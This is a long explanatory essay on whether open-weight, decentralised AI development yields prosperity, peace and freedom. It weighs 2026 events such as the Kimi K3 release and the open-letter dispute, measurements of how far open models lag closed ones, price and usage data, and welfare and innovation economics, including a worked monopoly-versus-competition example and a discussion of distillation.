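# Whether decentralised competition in open-source AI development produces good collective outcomes

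## What is claimed for open, decentralised AI development

Open-source AI development is the practice of releasing AI models so that people outside the developing organisation can download, change and run them on their own machines. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical values called parameters or weights. A developer sets the weights by training the program on vast amounts of text and other data, and releases the model by publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France publish weights, as do Google and OpenAI for some smaller models.

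Many people in the industry believe that open, decentralised AI development is good for everyone. They argue that when many independent developers copy and try to outdo one another, the result is widely shared wealth, a balance of power, and freedom for people to live as they like. Critics reply that having many developers guarantees none of this, because some harms fall on people outside the market and some are permanent. Most of the dispute depends on smaller claims about economics, security and the behaviour of AI systems.

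### The terms

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is an example. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that its weights fill 1.56 terabytes and that its licence requires businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they sell access to models and their group revenue passes $20 million in a year.

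In the strict sense, open-source AI includes the model's weights, its code, and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) claims this label for a family of models, one of which, with 375 billion parameters, ranked first or second among open-weight models on ten benchmarks. The label is disputed. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objected that Meta's Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Everyday usage is looser. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains the distinction carefully in its text but calls Kimi K3 "open-source" in a photo caption.

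Decentralised competition is development by many independent organisations that copy, adapt and try to outdo one another's work, with no one directing the whole. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 beat it in July, in tests that the British and American governments' AI institutes describe in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By October Z.ai led again with GLM-5.3, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

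An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't include it. If a criminal uses a free model to break into a hospital's records, the model's price doesn't include the harm to the patients.

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. A published algorithm is the clearest example. Open weights come close because downloading them does not use them up, but a developer can still try to charge some users, as K3's developer does through its licence. The chips that run the weights are a private good.

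### Who trains, who runs, who owns the chips

"Decentralised" can describe three different things, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

Training is decentralised when many organisations can build a capable model themselves. South Korea's government is paying for this through its "Sovereign AI foundation model" project, which produced the 688-billion-parameter model described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Running models is decentralised when many organisations can operate a model that someone else trained. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

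Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity, is much harder to spread. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that if everyone shares the same algorithms, unequal access to computation and data becomes the main remaining source of advantage. Larger open models tended to score higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, with a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameter count across nine models. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with about twice its parameters. Anyone may download K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people can run it at home.

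Releasing a model's weights can let people around the world run it while one company still does the training and ownership of the chips stays the same. Anyone who argues that open weights will spread power needs to specify whether they mean power over training, operation or chips.

### A strong claim and a modest one

The strong form of the claim is that open competition reliably produces good outcomes and that governments should leave it alone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for it in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he argued that companies large and small should build as aggressively as they can, that the state should protect no cartel, and that open source should spread without barriers. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his prediction that AI "may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic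 boom of all time". His firm's summary, in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), was that open markets, rather than regulation, should shape AI's future.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen widened the argument into a manifesto for technology in general. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) highlighted his belief that markets naturally correct themselves, and criticised him for ignoring or belittling evidence of social and economic harm. The "effective accelerationists", an online movement of the same period, shared his outlook and wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, guided by markets.

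In the June essay, Andreessen wanted open source to spread freely and Western AI to dominate the world. This is an odd pair of aims, because open weights don't ensure Western dominance, and by 2026 the best open-weight models came from China.

The modest form of the claim is that many open developers do better than a few closed ones. This is easier to defend, because a closed company can suffer a theft, make a mistake that outsiders cannot see, or abuse its position, and a world of three such companies has risks of its own. A single mechanism that regularly causes serious harm, and that competition does not correct, is enough to refute the strong claim. The modest claim survives such a mechanism if the closed alternative is worse. But it is incomplete until its proponents specify the alternative, since a few closed companies under strict public supervision differ from a few closed companies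 left to themselves.

"Good" needs the same treatment, because it covers at least three outcomes that can come apart.

Prosperity means that useful AI keeps getting better and cheaper, and that the gains, net of losses such as fraud and break-ins, reach people who neither build nor sell it. A falling price per query is evidence of this, but far from proof.

Peace means that no state, company or faction gains enough advantage from AI to dictate to the rest, and that wars and mass-casualty attacks do not become more common. These two requirements can conflict, because giving everyone a capability prevents a monopoly on it but also gives it to the people most likely to misuse it.

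Flourishing is the hardest to measure. It means that people can live by their own values. In practice, someone who dislikes one developer's rules must be able to pick another model, alter it or do without, and keep what they have built. A country could become rich from AI and still give its people none of this freedom.

### From OpenAI's founding to July 2026

The argument that wide access is a safeguard goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Elon Musk, one of the founders, said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom later wrote what was, as far as he knew, the first academic paper on the question. He found the near-term effects of openness mostly beneficial but the long-term ones uncertain, since openness might keep a small group from capturing the benefits but might also make the race to build dangerous systems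 more closely contested.

OpenAI later kept its leading models closed, and Meta began to argue for open ones. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the case in an essay released with Llama 3.1. His main reason was commercial, as Entrepreneur reported. He resented building on Apple's "constrained" platform, and he wanted Meta's models to become the industry standard, which he thought required them to stay open "generation after generation". But in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, according to Epoch AI.

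The dispute intensified when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. In a broader ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also places K3 very near the frontier on popular benchmarks, but disputes that Moonshot priced it as a discount substitute.

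Moonshot's own figures are more mixed than the headlines. In the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model scores higher than Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best, at web browsing (91.2 to 88.0) but lower on a very hard general exam taken without tools (43.5 to 53.3). K3 also leads on a test of long coding sessions, 42 to 35, though Moonshot concedes that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score. K3 was clearly behind the strongest American models at hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

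The White House was by then reportedly considering restrictions that would cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models without a licence. It also accused Moonshot of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which Moonshot denied. On 24 July, American technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with leading the effort, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Just over 20 companies signed at first, and the number later grew to 235, including Google and OpenAI.

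The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training their own models or paying top prices. They say open weights also increase competition among makers of models, chips and applications, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also argue that open weights can make AI safer, because many outsiders can examine the models and defenders need the same tools as attackers. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Most of this is the modest claim that open development is better than having a few closed providers. The signatories also have commercial interests. GZERO Media notes that open models create demand for Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips.

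Anthropic, which sells only closed models, was the only frontier developer that did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He accepted the letter's points about access and customer control, and its point about competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the matter.

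The disagreement is therefore narrower than the publicity suggested. Both sides accept most of the economic case but disagree about security. The camps also overlap. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help develop ways to deliberately slow frontier development.

In August the blogger Scott Alexander set out a neutral position in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that they could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". But he also expects them to be unsustainable, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model to commit crimes. He would not fight for a ban now. He argues that governments overreact to disasters, so the first serious AI-assisted attack will bring restrictions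 quickly, probably while the damage is still limited. He concedes that AI might improve so fast that no small biological attack comes first as a warning. In response to Amodei's concession, he says that if the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, praise for harmless ones may soon apply to very few models.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Alexander's patience depends on his estimate that the closed frontier is about six months ahead of the best open model. He counts on those months as time to see a danger coming and prepare for it.

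Several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the time between the date a closed model first scored at least as high and the open model's release. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used composite index, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, when the best closed model had already scored 60. The measure does not show how long open models will take to reach the current frontier.

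Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. The UK's AISI has published an estimate for hacking alone. The American institute, CAISI, tested a single Chinese model, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Date | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
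| April 2026 | CAISI's aggregate measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | Digital Watch |
| May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months (8 index points) | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Composite index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
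| October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Eight points on Epoch's index is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a lag of a few months can still be noticeable in use. The general estimates all predate Kimi K3. The two later ones cover narrow skills, and neither suggests that the gap has closed. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities have caught up. Those differences between capabilities are important for the security argument, since a model can be three months behind at office work and seven months behind at breaking into networks.

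### The steps in between

The argument that the world becomes richer, safer and freer when many developers release open models depends on at least seven steps. The strong claim requires every step to hold reliably, while the modest claim requires the steps to hold better, on balance, than they would under a few closed developers.

1. Competition from open models has to lower what people actually pay for useful AI, including the cost of running it.
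2. Somebody has to go on paying to train new models even though rivals can copy the results at once.
3. The many models have to differ in ways that matter. A hundred variants of one base model may all fail in the same cases.
4. Having the weights has to give people and countries real independence, even when others own most of the chips.
5. Developers who fear losing their place have to spend enough on safety anyway, including on harms that would fall on outsiders.
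6. Defenders have to gain enough from open models to keep up with the attackers who download the same files, and soon enough to prevent damage that nobody can undo.
7. Large numbers of AI systems, working for different owners with different aims, have to deal with one another without collusion, runaway conflict or sudden breakdowns that no single owner intended.

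## How open models affect prices and access

A company that keeps its model's weights private decides who may run the model and how much they pay. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can become a host, running the model and selling access to it. Customers have little reason to stay with an expensive host when its rivals run an identical file, so hosts undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of computing. They can charge that little because the developer has already paid for the training. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that Chinese models win mainly on price because of this competition among hosts, which range from Amazon to specialists such as Together AI.

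In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper on the marketplace OpenRouter. The correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in price (on a logarithmic scale). Model size probably matters more, since small models need less computing. In 2025 sixteen hosts offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered the closed model GPT-5. Five services listed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also closed, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. OpenRouter's data don't include what closed models cost to run, so nobody can tell from them how much of a closed model's price is markup.

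Hosts can charge less than a model's developer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a 2026 measurement study, found that about 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan when spread across selected hosts, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. But the comparison left out the cost of repeating failed requests and didn't establish that every host's answers were equally good.

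A developer's licence can also weaken the effect on prices. The commercial terms in Kimi K3's licence may help explain why most of its first hosts charged the same price as Moonshot, its developer.

### A worked example

Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − P units of AI use at a price of P, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A single seller's profit is (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. At that price, the seller sells 40 units and makes 1,600.

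The buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. At a price of 60, the keenest buyer would have paid 100 and the last would have paid no more than 60, so the surplus is a triangle with an area of ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

If many hosts can supply the same model, competition brings the price down to 20. Sales rise to 80 units, and the buyers' surplus rises to ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

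Buyers gain 2,400 from the change. Of this, 1,600 is profit that the single seller loses, which a developer could have used to recover its training costs. The other 800 is a new gain from 40 extra units that buyers value at more than 20 but would not buy at 60.

### When competition serves everyone

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved a precise version of the idea that competitive markets serve everyone. Their result, now called the first welfare theorem, is that a competitive market that meets certain conditions leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

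The first welfare theorem depends on demanding conditions. No buyer or seller can be large enough to move the price. Everything people care about must have a price, which rules out externalities. Buyers must know what they are getting, and people must always want a little more of something. Even when these conditions hold, the outcome may not be fair, because an outcome in which a few people own nearly everything can be Pareto efficient.

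Publishing weights brings the market closer to meeting the condition about size, since no single host of DeepSeek-V3 can dictate its price, but it does nothing about harm to outsiders. Suppose each unit of AI use in the example costs other people 30, through fraud or break-ins. Neither the hosts nor their customers pay this cost, so the price stays the same and competing hosts still sell 80 units. Society would do best to stop at 50, because every unit after that is worth less to its buyer than the 20 it costs to supply plus the 30 of harm.

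| | Single seller | Competing hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 20 |
| Units sold | 40 | 80 |
| Seller's profit | 1,600 | 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | 800 | 3,200 |
| Total, with no harm to outsiders | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Total, with harm of 10 per unit | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Total, with harm of 30 per unit | 1,200 | 800 |

Competition adds 800 of surplus and 40 units of use, so its gains and losses to society balance when the harm per unit is 20 (800 divided by 40). Society gains from competition if the harm is lower than that, even though some people are hurt, and loses if it is higher.

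This is a poor argument for monopoly. Most AI use is harmless and a small part is very harmful, but a high price doesn't separate the two, because a thief may be willing to pay more than a student. Prices also leave out some benefits to outsiders, such as research that other people build on, which strengthens the case for low prices. But the example does show that cheap, widely used AI isn't necessarily good for everyone. That depends on how large the harm is, which prices don't measure.

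### What buyers saved in 2025, and what they could have saved

Nagle and Yue also made the widely repeated claim that open models could cut prices by 70% and save buyers about $25 billion a year. They collected daily prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and cost about a sixth as much per token, a piece of text about a word long. Yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens used and about 96% of the revenue.

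Nagle and Yue then calculated what would have happened if buyers had chosen only by price and test scores. For each week of a 14-week period, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher than each closed model in use. For example, GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% on the science test, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 75%. If they found such a model, they counted all of the closed model's usage as moving to it, and otherwise they left the usage unchanged.

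They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks. Where several open models qualified, they tried picking the best performer, the cheapest, and the best value for money. On average, prices fell by 70.7% and scores rose by 14.3%. The median saving was $32.2 million, or 70.6% of what customers had spent.

Nagle and Yue estimated savings for the whole market by applying the 70.6% saving to 2025 spending of $35.1 billion, a figure they had projected from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. This gave $24.8 billion, and other estimates of the market's size gave savings of up to $48.3 billion. All these figures are extrapolated from OpenRouter's customers, an unusual group that accounted for less than 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that these customers are more eager than most to try open models, in which case the true savings would be higher.

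The $24.8 billion is an estimate of the savings that buyers missed. Nagle and Yue also estimated what buyers did save, by calculating how much more users of open models would have spent on the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The difference was 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, equivalent to between $350 million and $1.23 billion across the market. These savings are small partly because few people used open models, and partly because closed developers already sold cheap small models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Buyers could have made some of the missed savings by moving to a newer closed model.

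Both calculations hold usage and prices fixed, so they leave out the extra use that lower prices would bring, which was worth 800 in the worked example, and any pressure that open models put on closed developers' prices. Nagle and Yue think this pressure probably exists, and if it does, the real saving was larger than $1.23 billion. But prices within each family of models hardly changed during the months they studied, so any pressure must have acted mainly on the prices of new models.

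### How usage changed in 2026

OpenRouter's customers have since moved a long way towards open models. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories accounted for only 23% of its traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, although their use was still growing in absolute terms.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that American businesses already use these models widely because of their cost, customisability and near-frontier performance. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the report cites OpenRouter data from August 2026 in which 60% of American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn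 that such data could greatly understate usage, because companies that run a model on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

The report also found that American models cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. This figure is the top of a range, not a typical difference, and it compares only the prices of models that customers reach over the internet. The committees did not estimate what it costs a company to run a model itself, which can be expensive if the company's chips sit idle for much of the day.

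Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, gave the committees documents, written answers and briefings about their use of Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that between them they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. All three said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

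*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb built a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". DoorDash said it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files.

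Anysphere went furthest of the three companies, using additional training to turn Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into its own coding model, Composer 2. It claimed that Composer 2 performed comparably to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. This let a company that had never trained a frontier model sell a rival product, a kind of competition that hosting alone doesn't provide. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees picked these three companies because they used Chinese models, so the cases help explain why firms adopt them but not how many do.

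### A third of the usage for 4% of the money

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a long-standing advocate of open source, reported in July 2026 that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but earn only 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report but gives the usage share as 20%. The 20% and 4% figures almost exactly match what Nagle and Yue measured in 2025, so Mozilla may have paired a newer usage figure with an older revenue figure.

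In June 2026, Vercel's customers paid at least 13 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open models, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Vercel hosts web applications and passes requests on to AI models. Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of its tokens and 61% of the spending.

| Period | Data | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
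|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter, from Nagle and Yue | 21% | 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel, from Constellation Research | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 (publication) | Mozilla | about a third | 4% |
| August 2026 | OpenRouter, American requests only, from Uren | 60% | – |

Neither column measures how much good the models do. Token counts treat a line of spam and a line of medical research equally. Revenue understates the benefit of lower prices, because it falls when prices do. In the worked example, competition cuts total spending from 2,400 to 1,600 while the buyers' surplus quadruples. A 4% share of revenue is therefore compatible with large benefits to users, although it is bad for developers who hope to earn a living from it.

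### Why many buyers still pay more

Mozilla puts the average performance gap between open and closed models at 3%, but the gap can be much larger on difficult work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete long tasks on a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. The open model failed almost twice as often. If an employee has to find and repair each failure, their wages can easily exceed the savings from cheaper tokens.

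Buyers seem to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume, lower-value ones, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. The study also finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and concludes that buyers are not very sensitive to price. That inference is weak because the figure comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to cost more. If customers of any one model cared so little about price, its developer could keep raising the price and lose very few of them.

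Quality can't be the whole explanation, though. Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less usage than closed models with similar prices and scores. They list several possible reasons but could not measure them separately. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions and software to one model, and would have to repeat that work for another. Individual users would lose their chat history and the personalisation built on it if they switched, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out.

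Accountability also matters to buyers, since a large developer offers legal recourse if something goes wrong and a small host may not. Managers also protect themselves from blame by choosing well-known suppliers, as an earlier generation did by buying from IBM.

Some buyers are mistaken about open models. Nagle and Yue met people who believed that using an open model would expose their company's data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions put to a foreign model running on the company's own machines. Reliability or legal protection can justify paying a higher price, but these mistaken beliefs can't, and better information should make them less common.

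The rapid shift on OpenRouter suggests that some of these obstacles were temporary. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and new heavy users could have changed the shares even if no existing customer switched. Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he expects the leading closed laboratories to keep their premium as an oligopoly like today's cloud providers, because they sell integrated products that are very hard to copy. He expects open models to create more value overall, spread across many more companies.

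### Who can use them

Most people don't have hardware that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, but anyone with an internet connection and a little money can rent access to it from a host. Renters still send their data to someone else's computers and usually can't alter the model, so the full benefits of open weights go only to those who can run the models themselves.

Open weights are particularly useful where the law limits the use of foreign services. According to Mozilla, 47 countries restrict processing critical workloads abroad. A hospital or bank in one of these countries may be unable to use a service based in California, but it can use an open model run by a local host.

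A lack of skill and support seems to be a bigger barrier for businesses than hardware. In a survey by the research firm SlashData for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had deployed one in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Large companies were barely more likely to deploy open models than small ones, though they should have been far ahead if the price of chips were the main obstacle. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero therefore blames a lack of mature tools and support.

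Technically skilled start-ups find it easier to use open models than most small businesses do. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator cited the survey in a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and the founders it funds are not typical of small businesses.

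Access also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen without them. Nobody can take back the earlier Qwen models, so hosts can keep competing to serve those, but buyers who want the newest version again have only one seller.

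### Whether output has risen

Cheaper AI should eventually allow people to produce more, but none of this evidence shows that it has. Nagle and Yue measured prices and usage, Mozilla asked developers which models they use, and none of the House report's five findings concerns output.

Official statistics would miss part of the gain because gross domestic product counts what buyers spend and leaves out their surplus, which is the value they get beyond what they pay. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that AI chatbots give consumers $97 billion of surplus. That figure includes closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it can't be credited to open models.

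Gains inside businesses should be easier to detect, because a company that uses cheap AI well ought to produce more with the same staff. A convincing test would compare similar companies before and after some of them gained access to cheaper models. Token use is a poor measure of these gains, because a model that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

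## Who pays for models that anyone can copy

The worked example in the previous section left out the cost of training the model. Suppose that it is 1,000.

A single seller makes a profit of 1,600, so it recovers the 1,000 and keeps 600. Competing hosts charge 20, which covers only their own costs, and the developer that published the weights loses 1,000. A developer that expects this outcome won't train the model, so buyers won't get the 3,200 of surplus they would have had at a price of 20.

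Once the model exists, society gains more from competing hosts (3,200 − 1,000 = 2,200) than from a single seller (2,400 − 1,000 = 1,400), but only the single seller has a reason to create it. Economists call this a conflict between static efficiency, making the best use of what already exists, and dynamic efficiency, giving people a reason to create more. Monopoly doesn't fully resolve the conflict. If training cost 2,000, a single seller wouldn't train the model, even though buyers would gain 3,200 from a model sold at cost.

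A head start gives a developer a temporary monopoly. If the model stays useful for a year and the 1,600 arrives evenly, the developer recovers its 1,000 after seven and a half months without an equivalent rival. If an open equivalent appears after four months, it recovers only 533. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the difference between a three-month and an eight-month lag matters so much to whoever pays for training.

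### Schumpeter, Arrow and the inverted U

In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defended monopoly. He argued that the low prices competition brings do society more harm than good, because they destroy the profits that reward innovation (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*).

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained why competitive markets probably invest too little in research. Information costs almost nothing to pass on, so society gets the most from it when it is free, but a price of zero gives no incentive to produce it. If an inventor sells it on the open market, the first buyer can copy it and undercut the inventor. Patents help, but Arrow thought no law could fully protect something so intangible, since using information productively reveals part of it.

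Arrow also made an argument for competition, based on what economists call the replacement effect. A monopolist already makes a profit, so part of what it earns from an invention replaces income it would have had anyway. In the worked example, suppose that research cuts the cost of supply from 20 to 10. A single seller's most profitable price falls to 55 and its profit rises from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. If one of the competing hosts makes the same discovery, it can charge slightly less than 20, take all the sales and earn almost 800.

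The host has more reason to do the research, but only if it can keep the method to itself. If it publishes the method, its rivals' costs fall too and its gain disappears. The replacement effect is therefore a much stronger argument for competition between companies that protect their inventions than for competition between companies that give them away.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied the overall effect of competition on innovation in 311 companies listed on the London stock market from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by profit margins after allowing for the cost of capital. Innovation rose with competition until margins were down to about 5% of sales, then fell as competition increased further.

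Innovation can itself change how much competition there is, so Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis using privatisations, the European single market and interventions by Britain's monopolies regulator. These changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation, and the curve still had the same shape.

Their explanation depends on how far apart the rivals are. When two companies are level, fierce competition keeps both their profits low, and each can earn more by getting ahead. A company that is behind expects competition to take away most of the profit from catching up, so it has less reason to try. As competition intensifies, more industries end up with one company in the lead and another with little incentive to catch up.

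Griffith, who also worked on the 2005 study, and Van Reenen think the inverted U has "held up reasonably well". They cite American data linking competition to less innovation and Spanish data linking it to more. They find the relationship more positive than negative on average.

This is evidence against preferring monopoly in general, and it suggests that open models close to the frontier could push the leaders to innovate faster. But the British companies could patent their inventions, and they didn't give rivals a finished product to copy. Hosts that all sell at cost are at the most competitive end of the curve, where innovation was falling, and free copying may discourage investment more than ordinary price competition does.

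### Why companies publish weights anyway

Open models earn only about 4% of revenue where anyone has measured it, so their developers usually need another reason to train them. Many sell something that people need in order to use the model. Bostrom compares this to a software company that gives away its program to sell technical support. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement as its main example.

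Nvidia, which sells the chips, has published a family of models called Nemotron, in some cases with training data and recipes, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a study by Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank. In the worked example, a chip maker that earns 12.5 on every unit of AI use would recover the 1,000 cost of training from the 80 units that competing hosts sell, but only if it supplied all the hosts. A chip maker with a tenth of the market would earn only a tenth as much and still pay the full cost of training.

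Free weights also attract outside developers. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Xu and colleagues cite. Programmers who know Qwen well have a reason to stay with it, and some will become customers of Alibaba's cloud.

A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing, because few customers would pay a premium for its model. It also gains from doing research that it can't keep to itself, because, as Bostrom notes, original research builds "absorptive capacity", the skill a company needs to understand and use other people's discoveries. Openness also helps with hiring, since talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish, though this is a stronger reason to publish papers than weights.

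Governments provide some of the money. Taboga lists Chinese state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that help companies pay for computing and data. He warns, though, against treating any one model's low price as a subsidy. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". But The Wire China, which reported the speech, suggests Beijing may now need to set limits.

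Private investors also pay, hoping for later profits. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026 and was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at about $30 billion. That valuation, a hundred times revenue, makes sense only if investors expect the company to earn far more in future.

A company with any of these motives can still choose not to publish its next model. Meta and Alibaba both had many outside developers building on their models, and both have since kept a new flagship closed.

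### Learning from a leader's answers

Followers can reduce their own costs by distilling the leader's model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in 2015. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and a smaller "student" model trains on the answers. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) explains that companies routinely do this with their own models to make them faster and cheaper, often with little loss of accuracy. The controversy is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

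*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses distillation as a game between a leader and a competitor. The competitor buys answers from the leader at the market price, trains its own model on them and chooses a price for that model. Each extra answer improves the competitor's model by less than the one before, and Sen and colleagues assume that it never becomes as good as the leader's. Users who care most about quality stay with the leader, while others choose the cheaper model or use neither.

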